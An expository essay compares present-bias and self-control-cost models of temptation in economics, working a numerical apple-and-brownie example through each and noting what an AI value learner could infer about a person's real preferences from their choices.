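# Self-control costs versus present bias: rival models of temptation and what they imply about a person's real preferences

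## What the models disagree about

Economists and psychologists use "temptation" to mean a conflict between what a person wants when thinking ahead and what attracts them when the moment comes. Suppose someone will choose between an apple and a brownie at lunch. In the morning they prefer the apple, and they ask the cook to take the brownie off the menu. This request makes little sense on the usual economic view, because an extra option does no harm to someone who can ignore it.

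A person might ask the cook not to serve a brownie at lunch because they expect to eat it, or because they expect to resist it and find resisting unpleasant. The request looks the same to the cook either way. The two explanations differ over what the person would have done if the cook had refused, and over whether the brownie would have made them worse off even if they never ate it.

Shefrin (2025), in *Changing Utility Functions and Two-System Economic Models*, traces both ideas to the nineteenth century. John Rae and Nassau Senior treated abstinence as a discomfort in its own right, which Senior ranked "among the most painful exertions of human will". William Stanley Jevons and Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk instead stressed that people misjudge future pleasures, giving them less weight than they deserve. Modern models divide along roughly the same line. Models of present bias give extra weight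 to whatever happens now compared with everything later, while models of self-control costs treat resisting temptation as unpleasant in itself.

A menu is the set of options a person will later choose from. For example, {apple, brownie} offers both, and {apple} offers only the apple. Commitment means choosing a smaller menu now to make some option unavailable later. Lipman and Pesendorfer (2011) explain in *Temptation*, their survey of the theory, that a person free of temptation values a menu by its best item. Such a person who prefers the apple finds {apple} and {apple, brownie} equally good, and so has no use for commitment. A strict preference for the smaller menu is therefore evidence of something the standard account leaves out.

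Economists call this inference from choices to wants revealed preference. In its strict form, the theory also settles what is good for people, because it "defines the interest of people to be what they do" (Gul and Pesendorfer 2002, *Self Control, Revealed Preference and Consumption Choice*). A value learner, an AI system that estimates what a person wants from their choices and statements and acts on the estimate, has to make the same inference. If the person asks in the morning for the brownie to be removed and then eats it at lunch, the system has conflicting evidence and needs some model of temptation to combine it.

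### Quasi-hyperbolic discounting

The standard formula for present bias took about forty years to reach its current use. Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, showed that a person who makes the best possible plan for future consumption will generally not follow it later, even if every expectation about the future comes true. Strotz let the weight on a future pleasure depend on its distance from the present, so the weight changes as the date approaches. The person will then keep to the plan only if the weights shrink by the same proportion with each additional period of delay. This is exponential discounting, in which utility *t* periods away gets the weight δ^t, with δ no greater than 1. Under it, the trade-off between two given dates is the same at every earlier date.

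For any other pattern of weights, Strotz saw two sensible responses. A person can precommit by closing off options or arranging a penalty. Or they can give up on the ideal plan and choose the best one they will actually carry out, which Strotz called consistent planning. Strotz precommitted by taking an academic salary in twelve monthly instalments instead of nine, forgoing the interest.

The pattern that economists now use came from a different problem, saving by successive generations, which Phelps and Pollak (1968) studied in *On second-best national saving and game-equilibrium growth*. In that setting, the bias towards the present follows from parents' imperfect altruism towards their children, as Gonzalez, Lazkano and Smulders (2015) point out. Phelps and Pollak called the unbiased case "perfect altruism", according to *Perfect and total altruism* (2008).

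In *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, Laibson (1997) applied the formula to conflict within one person, replacing the generations with a sequence of selves, and named it quasi-hyperbolic. Psychologists had already found that animals, and then people, discount along a hyperbola, steeply over short delays and less steeply over long ones. Laibson's version reproduces that pattern while keeping most of the convenience of exponential discounting. O'Donoghue and Rabin introduced the term "present-biased preferences" two years later in *Doing It Now or Later*.

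Under quasi-hyperbolic discounting a person in period *t* ranks courses of action by

U_t = u_t + β(δu_{t+1} + δ²u_{t+2} + δ³u_{t+3} + …)

where each *u* is the utility the person experiences in that period. The factor δ carries ordinary long-run discounting. The factor β, when it lies below 1, shrinks the whole future at a stroke, and β = 1 gives exponential discounting back. The weights run 1, βδ, βδ², and so on. In the curve that Laibson drew to illustrate the formula, β is 0.6 and δ is 0.99, so the next period gets a weight of 0.594 and the one after it 0.588. Nearly all the fall comes between now and next.

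People change their minds because β discounts future costs but not present ones. O'Donoghue and Rabin describe an unpleasant job that takes seven hours on April 1 or eight hours on April 15. If δ is 1, a person deciding on February 1 prefers the seven hours, because both dates are in the future and β shrinks both costs equally. On April 1, the seven hours count in full while the eight count as 8β, so anyone with β below 7/8 puts the job off. Economists call this switch a preference reversal.

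Noticeable impatience over a single day is hard to explain unless people give the present special weight, beyond ordinary discounting. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015), in *Present Bias*, imagine someone who cares 1 percent more about today than about tomorrow. If that person discounted exponentially, the weight on a day one year away would be 0.99 to the power 365, or about 0.026. They would care roughly forty times as much about today as about that day, and nobody is that impatient.

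### The apple and the brownie in numbers

With δ set to 1, a simplification O'Donoghue and Rabin also make in their 1999 paper, β is the only discounting left. The apple gives 2 units of utility at lunch and 8 later. The brownie gives 8 at lunch and takes away 4 later.

| | At lunch | Later | Long-run total | Value at lunch if β = 0.4 | Value at lunch if β = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 2 | 8 | 10 | 5.2 | 7.6 |
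| Brownie | 8 | −4 | 4 | 6.4 | 5.2 |

With β = 0.4, the apple is worth 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 5.2 at the moment of choice and the brownie is worth 8 − 0.4 × 4 = 6.4, so the person eats the brownie. With β = 0.7, the apple is worth 7.6 and the brownie 5.2, so the person eats the apple. The choice switches at β = 0.5, where both options are worth 6.

In the morning, lunch is still in the future, so β multiplies every payoff and the person compares 10β with 4β. The apple wins whatever β is, so the long-run totals, 10 and 4, can represent how the person ranks the outcomes in advance.

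O'Donoghue and Rabin also want to use those totals to judge how well a person's life is going. In their 2015 paper they recommend "long-run utility", the sum with β set to 1, though they concede that economists have no agreed criterion. Strotz was more doubtful, because if "the individual over time is an infinity of individuals", then siding with the morning self against the lunchtime self is like siding with one person against another. The totals of 10 and 4 reflect what the person cares about in the morning, but it is a further claim that they also measure the person's good.

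### What the menu is worth in advance

How a person values {apple, brownie} in the morning depends on which one they expect to choose at lunch. A sophisticated person predicts that choice correctly and judges it by their morning preferences. A naive person predicts it incorrectly, in the extreme case by assuming that their preferences at lunch will be the same as in the morning.

A sophisticated person with β = 0.4 knows that their lunchtime self will take the brownie, so they value the menu {apple, brownie} at 4, the same as {brownie} alone. They value {apple} at 10, so they would give up anything less than 6 units to have the brownie removed. With β = 0.7, the lunchtime self takes the apple, so the full menu is already worth 10 and removing the brownie gains nothing.

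The menu is worth only as much as the item the person will end up eating, so its value is either 4 or 10, whatever β is. As β rises from 0.4, the value stays at 4 until β passes 0.5, then jumps to 10. For someone with β = 0.51, the apple is worth 6.08 at lunch and the brownie 5.96, so this person only just chooses the apple. A sophisticated morning self would still pay nothing to have the brownie removed, because the person will eat the apple either way and quasi-hyperbolic discounting has no term for the strain of a close choice.

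The result depends on the person knowing β. Someone who gives in on some days and holds out on others will average the two values, so an even chance of each makes the menu worth 7. Toussaert (2018), in *Eliciting temptation and self-control through menu choices*, warns that such a person can rank menus exactly as someone with costly self-control would, so it helps to ask people what they expect to choose as well as which menu they want.

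The naive person with β = 0.4 expects to eat the apple, so they value the full menu at 10 and don't ask the cook to remove the brownie. They then eat the brownie and end up with 4. Many people are presumably aware of their bias but underestimate it. In this example, underestimating it changes what a person does only if it leads them to expect to choose the apple. Someone whose true β is 0.4 but who believes it is 0.45 still expects to eat the brownie and wants it removed, but someone who believes it is 0.6 expects to eat the apple and behaves just like the fully naive person. A present-biased person therefore asks the cook to remove the brownie only if their bias is strong enough to make them eat it and they know themselves well enough to predict that.

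People who reverse their choices over time do not always want to commit in advance. In a 2009 experiment by Casari, which Lipman and Pesendorfer describe, 65% of subjects reversed their choice between a smaller payment and a larger, later one when the dates changed. Of those who reversed, 61.5% accepted a free commitment to the later payment, and 17.9% accepted it when it cost $2. Naivety would explain why some people reversed and still declined a free commitment. However, the evidence is limited because the choices concerned sums of money. Present bias applies to the timing of utility, and O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015) argue that choices between dated payments reveal little about it unless the subjects are short of cash.

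An apparent commitment may not reflect self-knowledge. A shopper who buys snacks in small packets, passing up the discount on large ones, might be guarding against overeating at home. Or the shopper might be naive, wrongly predicting every week that they won't want much, and choose the small packet because it holds as much as they expect to eat.

A value learner that had only the record of lunches would struggle to detect the conflict, because when a person abandons a plan, an observer sees only what the person did instead. Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2023) start from this difficulty in *Revealed Preferences for Dynamically Inconsistent Models*. They work out which patterns of choice, across many different sets of options, fit a naive person and which fit a sophisticated one. A record of behaviour therefore does carry some information about foresight, but only if the choices are varied. Someone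 who picks the brownie a hundred times from the same two-item menu could be naive, could be sophisticated but have no means of commitment, or could just like brownies.

### An option nobody takes

Suppose the person in the kitchen is asked a follow-up question and says, "I'd have the apple. But I'd spend the whole of lunch not having the brownie." If the forecast is right and certain, quasi-hyperbolic discounting cannot explain the request, because a person who will eat the apple already has a menu worth 10.

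*Temptation and Self-Control* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2001) treats resisting temptation as costly. In its example, a person prefers in the morning to have a vegetarian dish for lunch, but craves a hamburger at noon. They are better off ordering the vegetarian dish when the hamburger is on offer than having only the hamburger available, but they would be better off still at a restaurant that doesn't serve hamburgers. In this model, a menu's value depends on both what the person chooses and the most tempting option left unchosen. The planner-doer and dual-self models also make self-control costly, but they represent it as a patient self restraining an impulsive one.

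In the example, {apple, brownie} is then worth 10 minus the cost of resisting. If that cost is below 6, resisting is still better than giving in, and the menu's value lies strictly between 4 and 10, which a known β rules out. A person who ranks {apple} above {apple, brownie} and {apple, brownie} above {brownie}, and who expects to choose the apple, is a resister. Present bias is the extreme case in which resisting costs so much that nobody does it.

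The two accounts also differ on whether removing the brownie hurts anyone. In the present-bias model with β = 0.4, it hurts the lunchtime self, who gets an option worth 5.2 instead of one worth 6.4. An outside judge must side with the morning self to call the change an improvement. Gul and Pesendorfer consider it a merit of their model that it removes this conflict between selves. The person's preferences stay the same between morning and lunch, and removing an unwanted temptation leaves them better off without qualification. O'Donoghue and Rabin reply, in effect, that the long-run view is the natural one to take anyway. If the person would have eaten the brownie, both sides can usually agree to remove it, though for different reasons.

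The models disagree about whether removing a temptation helps someone who would have resisted it. Toussaert's example is a ban on smoking in public places. Both kinds of model imply that the ban can help smokers who are trying to quit. If resisting temptation is costly, the ban can also help former smokers who have not smoked since they quit, because they no longer have to resist cigarettes while others smoke around them. Counting failed attempts to quit would miss this benefit.

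Suppose a value learner watches someone choose an apple over a brownie every day for a year. If it assumes present bias with a known β, it will conclude that the brownie does no harm and that removing it wouldn't help this person. Under a model with self-control costs, the person may be slightly worse off at every lunch because they have to resist the brownie, and the learner can't tell how much worse off from choices on that menu alone.

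## Theory: planner-doer and dual-self models

In planner-doer and dual-self models, the self-control cost is whatever the patient self gives up to restrain the impulsive one. Because these models spell out the conflict, economists can calculate how large the cost is in a given situation and when a person can avoid it.

### One planner and many doers

Thaler and Shefrin (1981), in *An Economic Theory of Self-Control*, compared a person to a firm whose owner and manager want different things. A planner cares about the person's whole lifetime, while a new doer controls spending in each period and cares only about that period. The planner consumes nothing and gets satisfaction only from what the doers consume, so they disagree about when to consume. Without the planner's control, the first doer would spend everything within reach, leaving nothing for later doers. When Thaler and Shefrin (1977)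 first circulated the paper, they described it as Strotz's model with the missing control features added.

The planner can control the doer with rules or incentives, much as a firm's owner can either forbid a manager to sign large contracts or allow them and pay a bonus tied to profits. Rules limit the doer's options, as when an employer deducts pension contributions before the worker sees the money. Incentives leave the options open but change what the doer gets from them. A drinker who takes disulfiram, a drug that causes a violent physical reaction to alcohol, can still order a beer but will not enjoy it. Rules take little effort to obey but are rigid, since a pension fund restricts withdrawals whether the reason is good or bad. Incentives keep the flexibility but usually work by spoiling a pleasure. In the lunch example, asking the cook for {apple} is a rule, and training oneself to feel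 guilty about brownies is an incentive.

Shefrin describes the planner-doer model as the first formal economic model with two systems inside one decision-maker. But it covered only saving and did not precisely specify the cost of controlling the doer.

### The long-run self and the short-run self

*A Dual Self Model of Impulse Control* (Fudenberg and Levine 2004; final version 2006) extended the idea to other decisions and gave a formula for the cost of self-control. In the model, a long-run self faces a succession of short-run selves. Both get the same utility from the present, but the short-run selves ignore the future. Each period, the long-run self first chooses how much to alter the short-run self's preferences, which lowers utility for both. The short-run self then takes the action it now prefers. Because that response is predictable, the long-run self in effect chooses the action,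 at the smallest cost that will bring it about. The game between selves therefore reduces to an ordinary maximisation problem with an extra term for the cost of self-control. Quasi-hyperbolic discounting is harder to work with because its game between successive selves can have several equilibria.

At lunch, the short-run self considers only the immediate payoff, which is 2 units from the apple and 8 from the brownie. Eating the apple therefore means resisting 6 units of temptation. If resisting each unit takes half a unit of utility, the self-control cost is 3 and {apple, brownie} is worth 10 − 3 = 7. Giving in would yield only 4, so the person eats the apple. In the morning, however, they would give up anything less than 3 units to have the brownie removed.

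An observer at lunch could not distinguish this person from someone with present bias. Let γ be the cost per unit of temptation forgone. The person ranks each option by

now + later − γ(8 − now)

and dividing by 1 + γ turns this, apart from a constant, into now + later/(1 + γ). That is the quasi-hyperbolic formula with β = 1/(1 + γ), a correspondence that Fudenberg and Levine also point out for saving. A γ of 0.5 matches a β of two-thirds, and the person switches to the brownie at γ = 1, which matches the β of 0.5 found earlier. The difference shows up in the morning. A sophisticated person with a β of two-thirds values the full menu at 10, while the person who pays to resist values it at 7.

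### The bank and the nightclub

Fudenberg and Levine's main application divides each period into a visit to the bank and a visit to a nightclub. Nobody can consume anything at the bank, so nothing there tempts the short-run self. The long-run self decides how much wealth to leave on deposit and how much pocket cash, *x*, to carry. At the nightclub the person spends some amount *c*, no more than *x*, and afterwards returns the rest to the bank. The short-run self would like to spend all of *x*. As Fudenberg and Levine (2011), in *Risk, Delay, and Convex Self-Control Costs*, write the problem, the long-run self chooses *x* and *c* in every period to maximise

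Σ δ^(t−1) [u(c_t) − g(u(x_t) − u(c_t))]

where *u* is the utility of an evening's spending and δ is ordinary discounting. The difference u(x) − u(c) is the temptation forgone, and *g* converts it into a self-control cost, with g(0) = 0.

Suppose a person would spend $100 every evening if they had no self-control problem. If they carry $200 and spend $100, they incur a self-control cost of g(u(200) − u(100)). If they carry only $100, the short-run self can spend all of it, so they resist no temptation and the cost is zero. No plan can do better than carrying $100, because it leads to the spending they would choose without temptation, and self-control costs can only reduce utility.

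Without the bank, all the person's wealth would be within reach every evening. Resisting the temptation to spend it would be unpleasant, so they would save less. With logarithmic utility and a constant self-control cost γ per unit of temptation, they would save a share δ/(1 + γ(1 − δ)) of their wealth each period, instead of δ. For δ = 0.9 and γ = 1, the share falls from 90 percent to about 82 percent.

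Limiting pocket cash works perfectly only when the long-run self knows in advance what the evening should cost. Suppose a friend at the nightclub unexpectedly repays an old loan. The first dollar of the windfall is worth about as much saved as spent, but saving it now takes self-control, so the person spends it. They keep spending until another dollar would bring so little extra pleasure that saving it is worth the self-control. With logarithmic utility and a constant γ, a very patient person begins to save once the windfall exceeds roughly γ times their pocket cash. Someone carrying $300 with γ = 0.35 would spend all of a windfall of up to about $105 that night.

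If a person always carries only as much money as they spend, an observer never sees them resist temptation and so can't tell whether they have a severe self-control problem or none.

Fudenberg and Levine at first meant the bank literally. By 2011 they took pocket cash to be whatever the short-run self feels entitled to spend, which a person might set with a mental rule such as a $100 limit for the night. This makes the model fit people who carry credit cards, but it weakens the explanation. Unlike leaving money in a bank, a mental limit doesn't remove the option to spend more, and the model doesn't explain why the short-run self respects the limit without any exertion of self-control.

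### When each extra temptation is harder to resist

So far, the cost of self-control has been proportional to the temptation resisted. Fudenberg and Levine think the cost is convex, meaning that resisting twice the temptation is more than twice as hard. They start from experiments in which people chose cake more often while memorising a longer number. If memorising uses up a resource that self-control needs, self-control should use it up too, and each further act of restraint should cost more than the one before. The experimental result would also fit a constant cost per unit of temptation if memorising raised that constant.

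Convexity changes what people choose as well as how they feel about it. Suppose a menu has an apple, a muffin and a slice of cake. Let *u* now stand for commitment utility, an option's value when it is the only one available, and *v* for temptation utility, how tempting an option is at the moment of choice. Only differences in *v* affect the cost, so we can set the apple's *v* to 0. Let *z* be the temptation forgone, the gap between the highest *v* on the menu and the *v* of the chosen item, and let the self-control cost be *z*²/4.

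| | u | v | Net value in {apple, muffin} | Net value in {apple, muffin, cake} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 10 | 0 | 10 − 1 = 9 | 10 − 6.25 = 3.75 |
| Muffin | 7 | 2 | 7 − 0 = 7 | 7 − 2.25 = 4.75 |
| Cake | 1 | 5 | not available | 1 − 0 = 1 |

The person chooses the apple from the first menu and the muffin from the second. Adding the cake reverses the choice between the apple and the muffin, even though the person doesn't eat the cake.

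The apple gives 3 more units of commitment utility than the muffin, but choosing it means forgoing 2 more units of temptation. When the muffin is the most tempting item, forgoing those 2 units has a self-control cost of 1, which is less than the gain of 3, so the person chooses the apple. When the cake is available, even the muffin means forgoing 3 units, and going from 3 to 5 adds 4 to the cost, so the person chooses the muffin. With a linear cost of *z*, the extra 2 units would add 2 to the cost on either menu, and the person would choose the apple both without the cake (8 to 7) and with it (5 to 4).

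Economists usually assume that adding a new option cannot reverse a choice between old ones, and revealed preference relies on this. If someone took an apple over a muffin on Monday, but took the muffin on Tuesday when cake was also available, a value learner that made the same assumption would infer that their tastes had changed or that they choose at random. To account for the switch, it would also need to record that cake was available.

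Fudenberg and Levine's example of the reversal uses broccoli, frozen yogurt and ice cream. In *Uphill self-control*, Noor and Takeoka (2010) describe a dieter who skips a small dessert but takes it as a compromise when a large one is also available. They note that the reversal could also occur because the sight of the large dessert sets off a craving and weakens the dieter's self-control. Uncertainty about which temptation will arise can produce a similar pattern in how people rank menus. Such a reversal is therefore evidence against a linear cost with fixed temptations, but it does not establish that the cost is convex.

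Convexity also implies that people should show more restraint when their choice is less likely to count, which helps to separate these explanations. Suppose the cook will serve the chosen item only half the time and otherwise serve nothing. Every *u* and *v* in the table halves, but the cost of a given choice falls to a quarter. Even with the cake on the menu, the apple is now worth 5 − 1.56 = 3.44 and the muffin 3.5 − 0.56 = 2.94, so the person goes back to the apple. Fudenberg and Levine cite experiments on delayed payments that fit this prediction.

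### Fitting the model to data

In their 2011 paper, Fudenberg and Levine asked whether one set of parameter values could explain several puzzles about risk. They chose plausible values for a person's income, patience, attitude to risk and short-run horizon, then compared the model with evidence on small gambles, the Allais paradox (a well-known inconsistency in choices between gambles) and the effect of mental load on risk-taking. Most of the data fitted a subjective interest rate of 1 to 7 percent a year, a short-run relative risk aversion of about two, and a short-run self with a horizon of one day. A relative risk aversion of two means that when consumption rises by 1 percent, an extra dollar becomes about 2 percent less valuable.

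The results for small gambles hardly depended on the exact parameter values. The Allais results needed a plausible level of risk aversion, and the results on mental load were very sensitive to every parameter. Fudenberg and Levine also fitted the median subject in each experiment and assumed that different groups of subjects had the same preferences. Their model can account for many choices about money without changing its parameters between puzzles. But it doesn't directly measure how unpleasant it is to resist temptation, because they infer the self-control cost only from the choices it helps to explain.

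A one-day horizon is also a problem for the lunch example, because breakfast and lunch fall on the same day. The short-run self who wants the brownie is already in charge when the person talks to the cook at breakfast, so asking the cook to remove it then would take as much self-control as refusing it at lunch. The person would have to ask the evening before, when the request would take no self-control.

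Fudenberg and Levine (2012), in *Timing and Self-Control*, concede that their earlier dual-self model is too sensitive to timing. In that model, a commitment made in the same period as the temptation is worthless, but one made a period earlier can be very valuable, whether a period lasts a day or a minute. If self-control costs are convex, the model also implies that resisting two temptations at once is harder than resisting them in separate periods, even if the periods are a second apart.

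Their repair gives the impulsive self some concern for the future. This "shorter-run" self discounts by δμ per period, where μ lies between 0 and 1, and setting μ to 0 gives the old model. Future treats now tempt it a little, and less the further away they are. If refusing a treat on the spot has a self-control cost of 3 units, μ is 0.9 per hour, and δ is close enough to 1 to ignore, then the cost of committing to refuse it is about 2.2 units three hours ahead and about 0.24 units a day ahead. In the old model, the cost would drop from 3 units to zero at the boundary between two periods.

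To explain the second oddity, Fudenberg and Levine add a stock of cognitive resources that self-control depletes and time restores. Two refusals in quick succession then draw on the same stock, much as two simultaneous refusals do. The model can also describe a person who resists a persistent temptation for a while, then either gives in or pays a fee to be rid of it.

In the repaired model, committing itself takes self-control, so the demand for commitment is harder to interpret. Someone whose impulsive self looks a few hours ahead may find it too hard to call the cook in the morning, while a more short-sighted person can call easily. A failure to commit is therefore weak evidence that a person has no problem with temptation.

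### Choices that are mistakes

All the models so far treat giving in as a sensible choice, given how hard it would be to resist. Bernheim and Rangel (2004), in *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes*, argue that drug use by addicts is often a mistake. Past use makes people sensitive to cues, such as a smell or a familiar street, that can trigger use they do not want. Addicts know this about themselves and try to manage it.

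In an earlier version of the model, *Addiction and Cue-Conditioned Cognitive Processes* (Bernheim and Rangel 2002), each period begins in a "cold" mode, in which the person considers every option and its consequences. They first choose whether to go to parties where the drug is around, avoid such places at some loss of enjoyment, or enter a clinic where the drug is unavailable. Cues then arrive at random and may switch the person into a "hot" mode, in which they take the drug whatever their preferences. The chance of a switch depends on this choice and on how much they have used the drug before. Preferences are the same in both modes, and only the way the person thinks about the decision changes.

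In the lunch example, suppose the smell of baking puts the person into the hot mode half the time. The menu {apple, brownie} is then worth 7 to them, as it is to anyone with an even chance of giving in. A person with a self-control cost of 3 also values the menu at 7. Both would give up as much as 3 units to have the brownie removed, but when it stays on the menu, the first person eats it half the time and the second never does.

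Bernheim and Rangel's case against the rival models rests partly on what addicts report. Some say that using the drug is a mistake even while they are using it, which is hard to reconcile with a model in which people always do what they think best at the time. Some also enter clinics expecting to have cravings there but wanting to be kept from acting on them. In the models with self-control costs, the strain of resisting depends on what is available, so taking the drug away should end the craving too.

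The second point seems stronger. It suggests that making an option unavailable may stop people from taking it but not end the discomfort. Fudenberg and Levine reply to the first point that regretting a mistake may look much the same, in observed choices, as regretting something done when self-control was unusually costly. They read Bernheim and Rangel's model as one in which self-control is costless in the cold mode and infinitely costly in the hot one. In their own model, a person can always resist temptation at some cost, which is why a large enough windfall can prompt them to start saving.

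### What counts as the person's welfare

In the planner-doer model, the planner's preferences are the natural measure of the person's welfare, because the planner considers every doer's satisfaction while each doer considers only its own. Anything the planner gives up to control the doers, such as a pleasure spoiled by guilt, counts as a welfare loss.

Fudenberg and Levine call the long-run self's utility the obvious welfare criterion for their model. The long-run self shares each short-run self's enjoyment of the present and also cares about the future, so using this criterion does not override the short-run self's tastes. They acknowledge that the argument would weaken if the short-run self liked different things. Because the criterion subtracts self-control costs, removing a temptation can help more than pressing the person to resist it. In the cake example, the person's net utility falls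 from 9 to 4.75 when the cake appears. Of the 4.25 lost, 3 come from eating a muffin instead of an apple and 1.25 from added self-control costs. Pressing the person to eat the apple anyway would reduce their utility further, to 3.75, even though the apple has the highest commitment utility. Taking the cake away would restore it to 9. The 2012 version of the model keeps this criterion and also counts the effort of committing in advance.

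Bernheim and Rangel judge welfare by the one set of preferences the person has in both modes. Only choices in the cold mode reveal those preferences, although any pleasure from a mistaken choice still counts. Their model includes no cost of resisting, so removing the brownie gains the person 6 units on each day they would have eaten it and nothing on other days. Under Fudenberg and Levine's criterion, someone with a self-control cost of 3 gains 3 units every day, including days when they would have eaten the apple.

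## Theory: preferences over menus with a cost of resisting

Planner-doer and dual-self models assume a conflict inside the person and derive what the person will do. In 2001, Gul and Pesendorfer started instead from how someone ranks menus in the morning. They wrote down conditions that a tempted person's ranking ought to meet, and proved that every such ranking can be represented by a commitment utility, a temptation utility and a cost of choosing against temptation. The economist David Kreps had used rankings of menus in 1979, but to study people who like to keep their options open rather than people who prefer fewer options.

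### The axioms

The options on a menu are lotteries, such as an even chance of the apple or the brownie. A certain apple is a lottery with one outcome. The person can compare any two menus, and someone who prefers menu A to menu B and menu B to menu C also prefers A to C. The ranking is continuous, meaning that a slight change to a menu's options never changes its value much. It also satisfies independence, meaning that someone who prefers menu A to menu B still prefers it after mixing both, in the same proportion, with a third menu.

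Independence is a stronger assumption here than in ordinary choice under risk. A person facing a mixed menu chooses before learning the outcome of the lottery, so independence is plausible only if they don't care whether the uncertainty is resolved before or after they choose. People with convex self-control costs do care, because refusing a dessert they have only a half chance of getting takes less than half the effort of refusing a certain one.

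Gul and Pesendorfer's new axiom, set betweenness, requires that if menu A is at least as good as menu B, the menu that combines them is no better than A and no worse than B. This is weaker than the condition for a person free of temptation, who would find the combined menu exactly as good as A. Under set betweenness, if {apple} is better than {brownie}, {apple, brownie} can have any value from the value of {apple} down to the value of {brownie}.

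This rests on two assumptions about temptation. An option the person doesn't choose can never help them, and only the most tempting option on the menu does any harm. Say the person would choose *x* from the combined menu, and *x* comes from A. They could choose *x* from A alone with no more temptation around, so A is at least as good as the combined menu. Now say the most tempting item, *y*, comes from B. The person faces *y* even with B alone, so whatever they would choose from B, they can choose from the combined menu at the same cost of resisting. The combined menu is therefore at least as good as B.

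### The formula and the lunch

A ranking meets all these conditions exactly when there are utility functions *u* and *v* that give each menu A the value

W(A) = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y)

with *x* and *y* drawn from A. On a menu with one item, *x* and *y* are the same thing, *v* cancels and only *u* remains, which is why *u* measures commitment utility. On a longer menu, the second maximum picks out the most tempting item. If *x* is what the person chooses, the value is u(x) − [max v(y) − v(x)], and the bracket is the self-control cost. The person chooses whatever has the highest *u* + *v*, a compromise between what they would have committed to and what attracts them now.

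| | u | v | u + v |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Brownie | 4 | 3 | 7 |

This person picks the apple, because its total is 10 and the brownie's is 7, and incurs a self-control cost of 3. The menus {apple}, {apple, brownie} and {brownie} are worth 10, 7 and 4, so the person is a resister. If the brownie's *v* rises to 7, its total becomes 11 and the person gives in. The full menu is then worth 11 − 7 = 4, the same as {brownie} alone, because giving in takes no self-control.

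The switch comes when the brownie's *v* is 6. Each extra unit of temptation up to that point lowers the menu's value by one unit, and beyond it the value stays at 4.

The sizes of these numbers matter, as well as their order. Because the options include lotteries, the model implies that this person finds {apple, brownie} exactly as good as committing to a coin toss between the apple and the brownie, which also has a commitment utility of 7. Multiplying *u* and *v* by the same number doesn't change the preferences, but rescaling *v* alone does, so at any scale this person's self-control cost, here 3, is half the gap in *u* between the apple and the brownie. An economist could find the *v* of a doughnut by replacing the brownie with it. If {apple, doughnut} is worth 8 and the person would still resist, the doughnut's *v* must be 2. Gul and Pesendorfer recover *v* this way in their proof, using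 menus on which the person resists.

Strictly, a ranking of menus describes only what the person does in the morning, not what they choose at lunch. To connect the two, Gul and Pesendorfer extended the ranking to pairs of a menu and a choice from it, such as eating the apple with the brownie on offer. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2009), in *Temptation-Driven Preferences*, object that no choice could reveal much of this extended ranking. If someone would take the apple from a menu of three items, nothing they do shows how they rank choosing the other two from that menu. Gul and Pesendorfer had conceded the point, and their main theorems use only the ranking of menus.

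Later work treats the lunchtime choice as separate evidence. Lipman and Pesendorfer use an axiom, which they credit to Noor and Kopylov, under which a person must later choose an option if adding it makes the menu strictly better. Adding the apple to {brownie} raises the menu's value from 4 to 7, so this person must eat the apple. If they eat the brownie instead, they either mispredicted their own choice or never had these preferences.

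### When resisting becomes prohibitively costly

Multiplying *v* by a number *k* greater than 1 makes resisting harder. The self-control cost of the apple becomes 3*k*, and the person gives in to the brownie once *k* passes 2. For any finite *k*, they may still refuse a dessert that is only slightly more tempting than the apple. The limit as *k* grows without bound is the Strotz model, in which the person always takes the most tempting item, or the one with the higher *u* if two items tie. A menu is then worth the commitment utility of the item taken.

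Continuity fails in the limit. As the cook makes a dessert with a commitment utility of 4 gradually more tempting, the menu starts to lose value once the dessert is more tempting than the apple. With finite *k*, the value falls slowly, but in the Strotz model it drops immediately from 10 to 4. Gul and Pesendorfer therefore weakened the continuity axiom and proved that the weaker axioms allow only the formula above and the Strotz model. Both satisfy set betweenness, but in the Strotz model a combined menu is always exactly as good as one of its two parts, so no one is a resister.

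The choice of *v* introduces present bias. Lipman and Pesendorfer let *u* be the long-run total and *v* be the present-biased total multiplied by a strength σ. With β = 0.4, the apple and the brownie have the present-biased totals found earlier, 5.2 and 6.4, a gap of 1.2. If σ is 2.5, the self-control cost is 2.5 × 1.2 = 3, which gives the menus their values of 10, 7 and 4. Once σ passes 5, the person gives in to the brownie, and as σ grows without bound they become a quasi-hyperbolic discounter with a β of 0.4. With β = 0.7, the apple has the higher present-biased total, so the brownie doesn't tempt them, whatever σ is.

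### More than one lunch

Gul and Pesendorfer (2004), in *Self-Control and the Theory of Consumption*, extended the model to an unlimited number of periods. In each period, the person chooses how much to consume and, by the same act, which menu they will face next. Take a saver with wealth *w* and an interest rate *r* who feels tempted only by spending now. The value of their wealth is

W(w) = max [u(c) + v(c) + δW((1 + r)(w − c))] − v(w)

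where *c* is today's spending. The last term is v(w) because the most tempting thing the saver could do is spend everything.

Extra wealth therefore has two opposing effects on the cost of restraint. Spending an extra dollar satisfies some temptation, but having it also increases the amount a person is tempted to spend. If *v* flattens out as spending rises, the first effect is larger and restraint gets easier as people get richer, but if *v* steepens, restraint gets harder.

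The model also produces preference reversals even though the person's preferences never change. Someone who fixes their spending a year ahead faces no temptation on the day, so *v* drops out and they choose by *u* alone. Someone who decides on the day spends more because resisting is costly. Gul and Pesendorfer add that the advance choice must be binding. If people could borrow against the later reward, they would take whichever reward was worth more at the market interest rate, and no reversal would appear.

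In that model, the tempting course is to ignore the future altogether. Krusell, Kuruşçu and Smith (2000), in *Temptation and Taxation*, made it less extreme. Their consumer feels tempted to behave like a quasi-hyperbolic discounter, or "quasi-geometric" in their term, so the temptation utility of a plan is

σ[u(c) + βδW(next period's menu)]

with β between 0 and 1. If σ is 0 or β is 1, there is no self-control problem. If β is 0, the consumer feels tempted to spend everything at once. As σ grows without bound, the consumer's behaviour approaches that in Laibson's model. In between, they weigh the present against the future as if β were (1 + σβ)/(1 + σ). For the person at lunch with a β of 0.4 and a σ of 2.5, that comes to 0.57, which is high enough for them to eat the apple.

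Two households can then consume the same amounts and still differ in welfare. In a two-period version, Krusell and colleagues compare a household that lives off its own production with one that trades in competitive markets. The two households' consumption matches in both periods, but the trading household is worse off because markets would let it consume more today if it gave in, so it has to resist a larger temptation.

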